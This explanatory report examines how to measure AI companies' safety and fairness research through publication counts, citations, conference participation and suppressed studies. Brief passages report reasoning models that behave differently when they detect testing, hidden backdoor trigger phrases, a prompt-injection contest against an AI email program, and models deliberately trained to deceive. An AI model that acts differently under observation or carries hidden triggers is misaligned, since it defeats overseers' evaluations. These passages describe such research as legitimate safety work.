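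Using the larger totals, safety papers make up 16.7% of the companies' research papers and 12.2% of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues give 16% and 12% in a footnote, which suggests that the larger totals are correct. Companies still devote a larger share of their published research to safety than universities do, but the gap is smaller than the appendix suggests. Google DeepMind wrote 63% of the companies' papers, so the corporate share reflects Google's research much more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

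Even an accurate total can make safety's share of publications misleading, because the share depends on how much a company publishes on other subjects. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research on subjects such as the human genome and weather forecasting. The Future of Life Institute counted 33 safety publications from DeepMind between 2023 and 2025. If all of them were among the 233 papers on the company's index, safety's share would be 14%. That share would rise if DeepMind stopped publishing its weather research, without any increase in safety research.

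AI companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors would use it. As a result, safety probably makes up a larger share of a company's published research than of all the research it does. Companies also hold back some safety papers, so the size of this difference is hard to estimate.

### Why Anthropic looks better in one count than in another

The Institute's table lists 46 publications for Anthropic and 28 for OpenAI. Yet *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* concluded that people who judged the two companies only by their current output might rank them equally, and that Anthropic's reputation for safety came mostly from 2023.

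Both can be right about the figures, because a company can publish more safety research while safety becomes a smaller share of what it publishes. The Institute found that Anthropic's safety publications rose from seven in 2023 to 20 in 2025. If Anthropic had also published three other pieces in 2023 and 12 in 2025, safety's share would have fallen from 70% to 62.5%. The January analysis accepts that something like this may have happened, with Anthropic doing as much safety research as before while the staff behind products such as Claude Code started writing more posts.

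The two counts also used different material. OpenAI's 59 blog posts over ten years come to about six a year, but the Institute found 12 safety publications from OpenAI in 2024. The blog is therefore only a small selection of the company's research. At six posts a year, one extra post about safety would raise safety's share of that year's posts by about 17 percentage points. According to the January analysis, OpenAI also seems to have a higher bar for blog posts than Anthropic does.

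Anthropic publishes some of its safety research only on a separate website for its alignment researchers, and the count leaves out posts from that website. This makes Anthropic's share too low. If the company has moved more of its safety posts there over time, the omission could also explain part of the apparent decline.

The results also depend on the period counted. The January analysis follows OpenAI from 2016, long before ChatGPT, whereas the Institute's table starts in 2023. In that table, DeepMind has the most publications for 2023 and 2024 combined, with 24 to Anthropic's 18 and OpenAI's 14, although OpenAI published one more than Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic's overall lead over DeepMind comes entirely from 2025 and 2026, when it published 28 to DeepMind's 16.

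The Institute's count is the better guide to how much each company has added to public knowledge about extreme risks, because it counts research rather than announcements and applies one definition to every company. The January analysis was meant to show how a company divides its effort, which the Institute's table cannot show, but blog posts are weak evidence of that. Its author says the analysis's biggest fault is that it counts every post or paper equally, and that preprints would have been a better source.

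### Companies' own totals

Companies could settle some of these questions by counting their own safety papers, since they know who worked on each one and could list reports that outsiders miss. But neither Google nor Microsoft gives that count in its latest report on responsible AI.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes about eight studies from 2025 in its discussion of risks from advanced AI. One proposes safeguards for artificial general intelligence, another sets out a way to measure how useful AI is for cyberattacks, and a third presents a method for generating rules of behaviour for robots. Google offers several of these as examples, so they are not a full count of its research. The report does give a total for testing by one Google team, which completed more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which people tried to make the company's products misbehave.

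Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) does not give the number of safety or fairness papers the company published. It does report that between July 2025 and June 2026 the company carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. It also describes several pieces of research. In one, Microsoft's researchers found that reasoning models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. In another, they developed a scanner for hidden phrases that trigger bad behaviour in a model.

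A count of product reviews cannot replace a count of papers, because it measures how much checking a company does and will tend to rise as the company launches more products. The closest thing to a company's own count of safety papers is a publications index such as DeepMind's, but readers have to decide which entries concern safety.

A company that did publish a total would need to attach the list of papers and its definition of safety, so that readers could remove the entries they disagreed with and recalculate. For example, Google presents a set of tests for factual accuracy as research on AI risks, but the Future of Life Institute excludes papers on hallucination.

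### What happens to fairness research

A count can leave out all of a company's fairness research, depending on the definition used, including, for example, a paper showing that a hiring tool rates equally qualified applicants differently by race.

| Count | Treatment of the hiring paper |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Left out, because it does not concern extreme risks |
| Delaney and colleagues | Left out, because no category covers it |
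| Strauss and colleagues | Included, under "ethics and bias" |
| *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* | Depends on how the language model interprets the title |

These differences affect both the size of the total and which changes in a company's research it reflects. Suppose a company publishes 40 papers a year: ten on extreme risks, six on fairness, four on privacy and 20 on capabilities. The Institute would count ten of them, and Strauss and colleagues would count 20. If the company then replaced all its fairness research with work on capabilities, Strauss and colleagues' total would fall to 14, but the Institute's narrower count would stay at ten.

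A broad total can also miss a change in what a company studies. If a company with 20 papers by Strauss and colleagues' count replaced its six fairness papers with six on alignment, the total would stay the same, and only the breakdown by category would show the change. In published research, Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while their attention to bias declined.

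Strauss and colleagues go further and say that only academic researchers now pay attention to ethics and bias. The evidence for this is weaker. Their chart of paper numbers gives no figure for any category with fewer than ten papers, so readers cannot tell a small fairness programme from none. They also put each paper in only one category, so a study that tested a model for racial bias might count as "testing and evaluation". They noticed this problem with papers on sycophancy and persuasion, many of which had been counted under alignment, and counted those papers again separately.

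The study defines bias broadly enough to include differences by language and geography. Some companies have worked on these differences since the study's data ended in March 2025. Microsoft, for instance, reports launching a speech recognition leaderboard that covers 39 African languages. A count of only papers with "fairness" in the title would probably miss this work, although it concerns people for whom AI systems often perform badly.

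Researchers also need to study how AI systems treat people in actual use. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on medicine, finance, misinformation and several other high-risk subjects. These made up only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The universities had 53 papers on medicine, and the companies had nine. The companies have records of how people use their products, but Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to publish findings that could hurt sales or lead to lawsuits. University researchers are freer to publish such findings but usually cannot get these records.

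### Whether the papers are any good

Publication counts give minor papers the same weight as major ones. Stein-Perlman made this complaint in *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a post about Delaney and colleagues' study, which called counting papers "crude". A company that published twenty small studies that changed nothing would rank above a competitor that published one study other developers used to make their models safer.

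Stein-Perlman planned to deal with this by asking safety researchers to score each paper on the list, but gave up, largely because scorers would be hard to find. Even with enough scorers, the result would depend on the scale. Suppose they give each of the twenty small papers two points, for a total of 40. If the scale stops at ten, the single important paper can get at most ten points. If the scale has no limit and they give the important paper 50, its publisher gets the higher total.

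Citations are easier to collect. They measure how often other researchers have referred to a paper, and using them changes the companies' ranking a great deal. The table gives Strauss and colleagues' figures for all generative AI research, including work unrelated to safety, with credit divided among authors.

| Organisation | Citations per paper | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
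| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| Six universities together | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

Microsoft published almost six times as many papers as OpenAI but received fewer citations. For safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

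A single paper can greatly change a company's citation total. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to omit Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Including those citations would raise OpenAI's total by 73%, to about 30,700. The number of papers would barely change, since the dataset already contained an earlier version of the paper.

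But the same paper shows why citations are a poor measure of safety. InstructGPT's methods made chatbots more useful, so many of the researchers who cited it were probably trying to build better products. Citation counts also favour well-known companies and older papers, which have had longer to collect citations. After adjusting for topic, Strauss and colleagues found that the odds of being among the 1% most cited papers were about 4.5 times as high for corporate papers as for university papers. Better research could explain this, but so could fame or access to powerful models. Strauss and colleagues also note that universities often develop the basic ideas that companies later refine, and citation totals do not show who had the idea.

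Released code and data can be more useful than the paper that describes them, because other researchers can build on them. Microsoft ran a contest in which more than 800 people tried to trick an AI email program with hidden instructions, and it published over 200,000 of their attempts as a dataset that anyone can use to test defences. A dataset like this would add at most one publication to most counts. The Future of Life Institute's list accepts tools, data and model weights, but these almost always come with a paper, so they rarely add to a company's total.

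Counting publications may be unfair to companies that release their models openly. DeepSeek has no publications in the Institute's table, but it releases its models along with copies saved partway through training, which the Institute considers useful for outside research. Researchers can use these copies to study how a behaviour develops, which they cannot do with a model they can only question through a website. The Institute recognises such releases under a separate heading, support for external research, but they are not evidence that DeepSeek itself studies safety.

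None of the four counts shows whether another team has replicated the findings. A safety method that works only on its inventor's model counts the same as one that several laboratories have confirmed. Checking every paper would be a lot of work, but someone could check each company's five most important papers and report whether the code is public, whether others have replicated the main result, and whether any developer uses the method. This would give readers a better idea of quality than a citation total, though people could disagree about which five papers to choose.

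Even a good measure of quality would not show how much credit the company deserves. Stein-Perlman argues that most of the credit belongs to the researchers. A company helps by paying them and giving them access to powerful models, and does harm if it makes them publish less. On this view, a long list of excellent papers mostly shows that good researchers want to work there.

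## Conference participation

AI researchers often publish new work at conferences instead of in journals, so much of the review by outside experts happens there. Companies present papers at conferences, but they also run workshops, sit on committees, sponsor the event and recruit staff. These activities differ greatly as evidence of a commitment to safety or fairness.

### How a conference chooses papers

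The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) describes its selection process in detail. It received 985 papers for its 2026 meeting in Montreal (FAccT, 2026). The organisers rejected 52 for breaking rules such as those on length and anonymity. Three reviewers, who were not supposed to know the authors' names, assessed each remaining paper, overseen by an area chair. Authors had three days to answer the reviews. The area chairs then accepted 109 papers, asked for revisions to 304 and rejected the rest. They later accepted 216 of the revised papers, bringing the total to 325, or 33% of submissions.

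When a conference accepts a company's paper, several experts have judged it good enough to present. Hiding the researchers' names and employers makes a company's fame less likely to influence reviewers, although they may recognise a paper that is already online. But reviewers do not normally repeat the experiments, and they are short of time. FAccT's reviewers had an average of 4.4 papers each, and the organisers acknowledged that some reviews lacked detail. Reviewers also see only the work that a company has let its researchers submit.

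Accepted papers form the main programme. Most large conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single subject where papers usually get a lighter review.

| Form of participation | What it shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Paper in the main programme | Reviewers thought the work good enough | Whether others can repeat the result, and whether the company uses it |
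| Workshop paper | The workshop's organisers found it relevant | Whether it would pass a full review |
| Organising role | Staff help decide what the conference discusses or accepts | Whether their employer influences those decisions |
| Sponsorship | The company paid | Whether it does any research on the subject |
| Stand | The company is recruiting or promoting its products | Whether it does any research on the subject |

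Sponsorship is cheap for a large company. FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* sets prices from $10,000 to $75,000. At Anthropic's average staff cost in the first half of 2026, $75,000 would pay for one employee for about three weeks. The highest level includes a mention in the opening and closing sessions, a large logo on the website, eight free places and access to a database of attendees who have agreed to share their contact details. It does not include a place in the programme.

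### Where safety and fairness papers appear

The main machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). They cover the whole field, so safety and fairness papers appear beside work on making models faster or more capable. FAccT and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) are much smaller and focus on how AI affects people and how society should govern it. FAccT invites legal, philosophical and sociological research as well as technical work.

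The table combines Silva's count of main-programme papers in 2025 with Stanford HAI's estimate of the share about responsible AI, which includes safety, fairness, privacy and transparency.

| Conference | Papers in 2025 | Share about responsible AI |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 5,286 | 8% |
| ICLR | 3,703 | 8% |
| ICML | 3,330 | 8% |
| AIES | 238 | 55% |
| FAccT | 206 | 67% |

The large conferences matter more than these percentages suggest. Eight percent of NeurIPS papers is about 420, twice as many as FAccT published on all subjects.

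Across these five conferences and AAAI, another large AI conference, Stanford HAI found 1,521 papers on responsible AI in 2025, up 19% from 1,278 in 2024. Papers on security and safety rose 23% to 641, and papers on fairness and bias rose 13% to 462. Stanford HAI counts some papers under more than one topic. It breaks the papers down by country but not by type of employer, so its figures do not show how many came from companies.

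The researchers searched for keywords and probably missed some relevant papers. By their count, a third of the papers at FAccT, a conference devoted to responsible AI, were not about responsible AI.

### Safety overtakes ethics

Silva's more comprehensive study covers 69,290 main-programme papers from 2020 to 2025 at the same six conferences, which include three on language processing and a small one on equity and access. Silva used a language model to classify each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, based on its title and abstract. After a closer check of the safety and ethics papers with the model, Silva dropped those in which safety or ethics was only a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

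The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking ethics, which had 1,213 papers in 2025. Almost all safety papers appeared at the machine learning and language conferences. Only 63 appeared at the three conferences devoted to ethics and society, compared with about a third of the ethics papers.

Papers on fairness and discrimination make up 42% of the ethics total, or 2.6% of all the papers in the study. At NeurIPS and ICML, almost half of the ethics papers are about privacy, so a company could present several ethics papers at NeurIPS without having studied fairness or discrimination.

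Silva also found that only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in the title or abstract, and none names Black communities. The numbers are low partly because of Silva's narrow definition of safety, so Silva also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, whether or not they were classed as safety papers. Only three described racial harm as a safety problem. A paper may discuss race only in its main text, so the finding reflects what researchers choose to emphasise.

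A second language model agreed with the first on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics. The definition of safety affects the results much more than the choice of model. An earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition. Of the 1,882 matching papers they had called safety, Silva's model put only 27% in that class. Silva used the same definition for every year, so the growth in safety papers is more reliable than the exact number.

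The measured trend depends partly on the method. According to Stanford HAI, responsible AI has stayed at around 8% of papers at the large conferences since 2019. Silva found that safety and ethics papers together rose from about 5% of the total in 2020 to 12% in 2025. The studies cover different conferences, and a list of keywords may miss newer subjects that a language model can recognise.

Silva found that safety research has grown at conferences but did not record where the authors worked, so the additional papers could have come from companies, universities or both.

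### Research that skips the conferences

Only 28 of the safety papers in Silva's study were mainly about controlling misaligned models, scheming and deception, tests of dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Silva was surprised to find so little peer-reviewed work on the catastrophes that safety researchers warn about. But the study left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where AI companies publish much of their safety research.

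Conferences are slow for a company that releases a new model every few months. Authors submitted their papers to FAccT in January 2026, received final decisions in April and presented their work in June. A company can post a preprint as soon as it is ready, but readers must then judge the work without reviewers' assessments.

Companies may have begun to move away from conferences several years ago. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the funding acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were turning to preprints and their own websites, as OpenAI did for its technical report on GPT-4. They also mention the pandemic and cost-cutting as possible causes. The evidence is indirect,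 because a paper by a company's own staff may not acknowledge any funding.

A company with many accepted safety papers is very likely doing serious research, but one with few may publish elsewhere.

### Reading a company's conference list

Large companies often publish a list of everything they present at a conference. Suppose a company lists 120 papers at a machine learning conference, 80 in the main programme and 40 at workshops. It labels 18 of them "responsible AI". Eight of these are in the main programme, five on safety and three on fairness, and the other ten are at workshops.

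In the main programme, 10% of the company's papers are about responsible AI, and 6.25% are about safety specifically. These shares are about average for the field. By Silva's definitions, 6.4% of all main-programme papers at the machine learning and language conferences in 2025 were about safety and another 4.2% were about ethics. The company could still accurately say that 15% of its papers were about responsible AI, which would make it seem unusually committed.

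Readers can make this comparison only if the company separates workshop papers from main programme papers, and safety papers from fairness papers. Labels for the same research also vary. Silva would class a paper on explaining an ordinary image classifier's decisions as reliability research, but a company might reasonably put it under responsible AI.

### The comparison with tobacco

Companies also sponsor many of the conferences where their researchers present. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (Wang, 2026) records 19,124 sponsorships by 3,474 companies between 2000 and 2024. Fewer than a fifth of the companies provided 80% of the sponsorships. The number of sponsors in machine learning rose sharply after 2015. Wang treats sponsorship as a sign that a company thinks well of a conference. Critics worry more about what the company gets in return, including a better reputation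 and influence over what researchers study.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry. In the 1950s, as evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies set up a body to fund independent research. By 1986 it claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. In a 1990 trial, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the industry had funded. Much of the research was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Publication counts can therefore be misleading, because a company can fund thousands of sound papers while avoiding the question that matters most.

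Abdalla and Abdalla found that at least two large technology companies had sponsored NeurIPS at the highest level every year since 2015. They also found that all but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser with current or recent ties to such a company. The exception was a workshop on finance, which featured the heads of AI at several big banks.

They also looked at computer science professors at four leading universities. Among those who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 of 33 (58%) had received money directly from a large technology company. The share was almost identical among all professors working on AI, at 48 of 83. This suggests that technology companies fund AI research broadly rather than singling out their potential critics.

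Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding can change what researchers study even if nobody intends it to. They do not claim that technology companies set out to influence academics, which they say they cannot prove. They acknowledge that the comparison with tobacco is imperfect, since technology has brought large benefits and its harms are harder to demonstrate than deaths from smoking.

Gnewuch and Ruas found only modest differences in what researchers cite. In industry-funded papers, 77% of citations went to the ten most-cited fields, compared with 72% in papers without funding. Industry-funded papers cited one another more than average, but this tendency was stronger among publicly funded papers and among unfunded papers. Citation data cannot show which questions researchers decided not to ask, so these comparisons are not conclusive.

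### FAccT's dispute over sponsors

FAccT has had to decide whether to take money from companies that its speakers criticise. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, senior figures in Google's ethical AI team, left the company in the winter of 2020–21. FAccT then suspended Google as a sponsor while it reconsidered its policy, according to Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts’ exit*. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) later presented a paper at FAccT on the conference's own ties to companies. The paper's acceptance is some evidence that sponsors did not control the programme.

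FAccT's steering committee voted to reject Google and Meta as sponsors that year, but the conference took $75,000 from DeepMind, which shared a parent company with Google. Barocas and Hildebrandt warned in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (2023) that such votes might exclude only companies involved in recent controversies, even when other sponsors were similar.

Their review, which FAccT commissioned, shows that refusing all company money would be hard. Sponsors gave $365,000 in 2022, nearly half of the conference's income, and 71% of that came from companies. Registration fees brought in $187,000, but the venue, streaming, online platform, event management and a fee to FAccT's parent society cost $336,500. Without sponsors, FAccT would also have struggled to pay for travel grants, which help students and people from poorer countries to attend.

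Barocas and Hildebrandt also defend sponsorship as a kind of tax on companies that contribute to the problems under discussion. They add that charitable foundations are not fully independent either, since many depend on technology fortunes and invest in technology companies. A conference that relied on foundations might also divert money from campaign groups that cannot seek industry funding.

### Disclosure, independent review and access

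FAccT's rules are meant to prevent sponsors' money from influencing decisions about research. Sponsors have no say over papers or speakers and cannot specify how the conference spends their contributions. ACL, which runs major conferences on language processing, has adopted similar rules. EAAMO, the equity and access conference in Silva's study, reserves the right to return money that conflicts with its mission.

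These rules do not cover the people who run the conference. In 2023, 18 of the 72 members of FAccT's steering committee had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences, and seven of the 18 were connected to Microsoft. Barocas worked at Microsoft Research, a conflict of interest disclosed in the review. Barocas and Hildebrandt recommended allowing no more than two committee members from any one organisation and barring members from voting on sponsors that employ or fund them.

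They also recommended that FAccT publish how much each sponsor pays and take no more than 20% of its sponsorship money from any one of them. FAccT's current policy does not include the 20% limit. In it, FAccT promises to share budget details at a meeting during the conference and later in an online chat group, which is less useful to outsiders than publishing them. Many sponsor pages give even less information. For its 2026 conference, ACL lists Alibaba Cloud as a "diamond" sponsor and Meta, Apple and Baidu as "platinum" sponsors, without amounts beside their names.

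The debate has focused on conferences about ethics, but nearly all the safety papers in Silva's study appeared elsewhere. In 2023, Barocas and Hildebrandt found sponsorship guidelines at NeurIPS but none at ICML. Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding* argues that every computer science conference should examine the effects of company money.

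Some academics told Abdalla and Abdalla that peer review was enough protection. The pair replied that public health research also has peer review, and that people in that field did not consider it a solution to tobacco funding. Reviewers can find errors in the papers they receive, but they never see the studies that researchers didn't propose for fear of upsetting a funder. Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure is also too weak, because it reveals a conflict of interest without removing it. They would prefer to cut or severely limit financial ties between companies and researchers.

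Cutting those ties would make some research harder, because companies control the systems that academics want to study. According to Strauss and colleagues, independent researchers usually lack usage records, reports of safety failures and the data used to adjust models. An academic who works with a company may get some of this material, but may also need the company's approval to publish. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that critical research is nearly impossible without access, and want laws that require companies to open their systems to researchers with no ties to them. Strauss and colleagues propose standard ways for outsiders to obtain data on products in use, with legal protection for that access.

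## Research that companies do not publish

AI companies usually review their researchers' papers before the researchers can submit them to a conference. This review can protect users, the public and trade secrets, but it can also remove results that would embarrass the company. Outsiders rarely learn that an unpublished paper exists or why it did not appear.

### How a company reviews a paper

Suppose researchers at an AI company find that its chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in poor English. Their draft contains the test questions, extracts from real conversations and a comparison with two rival chatbots. Companies organise their reviews differently, but reviewers at almost any company would have several kinds of questions about this draft.

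| Check | What might worry reviewers | A reasonable change | A change that would mislead readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | The extracts could identify users, and people suing the company could quote the findings | Replace the extracts with invented examples | Delete the finding that people could come to harm |
| Security | Some questions get round the model's restrictions | Leave out the wording that works | Leave out the fact that the restrictions failed |
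| Commercial | The draft describes an unreleased model | Wait until the release | Drop the results for that model |
| Reputational | Journalists may write that the chatbot endangers immigrants | Explain how large and how certain the difference is | Call a clear difference "mixed results" |

The company can then release the paper, ask for changes, delay it or refuse permission. A refused paper leaves no public trace, and a revised one looks complete because authors do not normally list what a lawyer asked them to remove. Delay does the least damage to the science, but developers replace their models so often that a delayed paper may describe a chatbot that is no longer in use.

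Review can also stop research before it starts. A manager may reject a proposed study, or researchers may learn which subjects cause trouble and stop proposing them.

Even staff who accept the need for review can find it too restrictive. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, said limits on publishing were one reason he left in October 2024. He had helped write the company's publication policies and thought some limits were reasonable, but so many people now reviewed each piece of work that he struggled to publish on subjects he considered important. OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its staff to other teams, according to Fortune (2024).

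### Good reasons to withhold research

Some safety research would help people cause harm if a company published all of it. To guard against a trick that defeats a model's restrictions, other developers may need a detailed description of it, but the same description would help an attacker. For this reason, Delaney and colleagues think companies are especially likely to withhold work on robustness, which includes defending models against hostile inputs. Privacy is another good reason to withhold material, since people who tell a chatbot about an illness are not doing so to have it published.

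Commercial reasons are harder for outsiders to judge. A company that publishes dual-purpose research, for instance, may be helping its rivals. Delaney and colleagues add that publication could affect national security if foreign governments used the results. They also mention that writing a paper takes time.

Security can also justify restricting research on other subjects. Suppose a company's model finds weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. The company could warn the government and restrict access to the details until others had fixed them. This research would concern flaws in cryptography rather than ways to keep AI systems from causing harm, so it would not be safety research, but the same reasoning would apply to a safety paper that contained a reliable way to get weapons advice from a chatbot.

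Companies could often withhold the details of their safety research and still tell the public that the findings exist. They could publish a failure rate without the prompts that caused the failures, or averages without the conversations behind them. Concerns about danger, privacy or competition seldom require a company to hide that it carried out a study.

### Google and the Gebru paper

In 2020, shortly before she left Google, Timnit Gebru wrote a paper with colleagues inside and outside the company about the risks of ever larger language models. They discussed the biases that models learn from text, the environmental cost of training, and the danger that readers will mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it.

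Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru asked who had objected and exactly what they had said, and said she would arrange to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her.

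Members of her team replied that Google often approved papers at short notice. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The authors may have left out relevant research, as Dean said, but Google may still have treated them unfairly by holding them to a standard it did not apply to everyone.

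The paper came out at FAccT in March 2021, so readers can judge it for themselves, which they cannot do when authors quietly accept a company's refusal to let them publish. The dispute also made the paper far better known.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers about generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report as saying that one researcher could not imagine the company releasing its papers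 on the transformer, the design behind most language models, for general use today.

These rules mainly protect methods that rivals could copy, so they are not strong evidence that the company hides safety problems. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports a more worrying claim from researchers, that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. If that is true, published comparisons between models may be unreliable taken together, even when each one is accurate.

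DeepMind says its new rules let researchers find out early what they can publish, so they waste less effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year (its reply is summarised at joshuaberkowitz.us). That total does not address the complaint about which papers are missing. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that it does not block papers about security flaws, although it gives affected companies time to fix the flaws. The Future of Life Institute counted slightly fewer DeepMind safety publications in 2025, but the drop is too small to show that the new rules affected safety research.

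OpenAI faced a similar complaint about its economic research. In 2025 Wired reported that the company had become "more guarded" about negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees left over the issue, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Wired reported that one of them, the data scientist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues the team faced a growing conflict between rigorous analysis and advocacy for OpenAI.

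OpenAI's Jason Kwon told staff that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems. OpenAI also pointed out that it had hired a chief economist and broadened its economic research. Managers may reasonably want a response ready when they announce bad news, but that justifies only a short delay in publishing.

OpenAI now brings in outside economists, including university professors who work part-time and lead their own research. They have other jobs to return to, so they can object more easily than full-time staff. Whether this protects unwelcome findings depends on who decides what gets published. The scientists OpenAI funds to study AI's effects on children control their own conclusions, and the same terms would suit its economists.

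### Meta's child-safety research

The most detailed evidence about internal review comes from Meta, where whistleblowers and lawsuits have made private documents public. The research was about young people on social media and in virtual reality (VR), rather than AI models. But Meta also develops AI, and its lawyers could treat chatbot research the same way.

Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, described the company's review process to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025). He alleged that Meta tightened its control over research after another whistleblower, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal research on teenagers' mental health in 2021. He said that researchers in sensitive areas had to get a lawyer's approval for their plans, data and reports, and that Meta ruled out some topics and questions, stopped some studies midway, and softened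 or erased findings. Five other current and former researchers joined him in the disclosure. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports their claim that lawyers sometimes vetoed safety research.

In one of Sattizahn's studies, 44% of people using Meta's VR headsets reported harm in the previous three weeks, most often rudeness. Harm in VR caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. Sattizahn says Meta then removed the questions about emotional and psychological harm because it considered the answers too risky to know. Later surveys without those questions could have been accurate and still missed this kind of harm.

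Sattizahn also alleges that Meta told him to erase evidence from Germany that children had faced demands for sex acts and nude photos in VR. Meta spokesperson Dani Lever replied that privacy rules require companies to delete information they collect from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. In his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn responds that the team did not interview the child or collect identifying details, and that the child's mother had consented.

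Meta denied that lawyers could approve or reject projects and said that lawyers never edited results. Sattizahn said lawyers edited the results in nearly every report he published after Haugen's disclosures. Meta also said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in VR since 2022. That count excludes the studies Meta turned down and does not show how many of the approved studies it changed.

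Court documents support part of Sattizahn's account. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams read four internal documents that Meta wanted to keep confidential as legal advice. In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove material showing that Meta knew about teenagers' vulnerability, because government investigators could use that material. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. In the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought legal advice to obscure its liability, and ordered it to hand over the documents. She did not decide whether Meta had committed misconduct. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried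 to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

Other judges have been more cautious. In January 2026 a federal judge in California held that the exception Williams had used, which removes confidentiality from legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud, did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). Business groups asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to reverse Williams's order, arguing that her approach threatened routine advice on reducing the risk of lawsuits (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*). The court refused in July because it saw no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), which is a narrower conclusion than that Williams was right.

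*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general, without admitting wrongdoing. According to the privacy group EPIC, the states had relied heavily on Meta's own research and communications, which they obtained through the courts. An AI company might conclude from this that it should act quickly on what its researchers find, or that some research is too risky for the company to carry out.

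### Which topics companies have reason to study

Delaney and colleagues tried to allow for unpublished work by asking what companies stand to gain from each kind of safety research. Besides counting 80 papers, they judged how research on each topic would affect a company's reputation, and how much it would help the company deal with regulation and make its products more useful. The table gives some of their judgements.

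| Topic | Reasons to study it | Reasons to avoid it or withhold results |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive | Methods for supervising future systems take years to pay off |
| Interpretability | Attracts skilled researchers and may help to improve models | Could lead governments to require explainable decisions sooner |
| Robustness | Lets customers use AI in riskier settings | Could help attackers |
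| Honesty | Reduces false answers | Could help rivals improve their models |
| Safety evaluations | Helps a company show regulators that a model is safe | A failed test could damage its reputation |
| Interactions between AI systems | Helps AI agents work together | It may be unclear which developer is to blame for a failure |
| Deliberately misaligned models | Few commercial benefits | Could alarm the public, encourage regulation and increase legal liability |

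For the topic in the last row, researchers train a model to behave badly, for example by deceiving people, to test whether safety methods would correct it. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting this topic and two others, new designs that are safe from the start and interactions between AI systems. They suggested that governments, charities and universities might need to fund all three.

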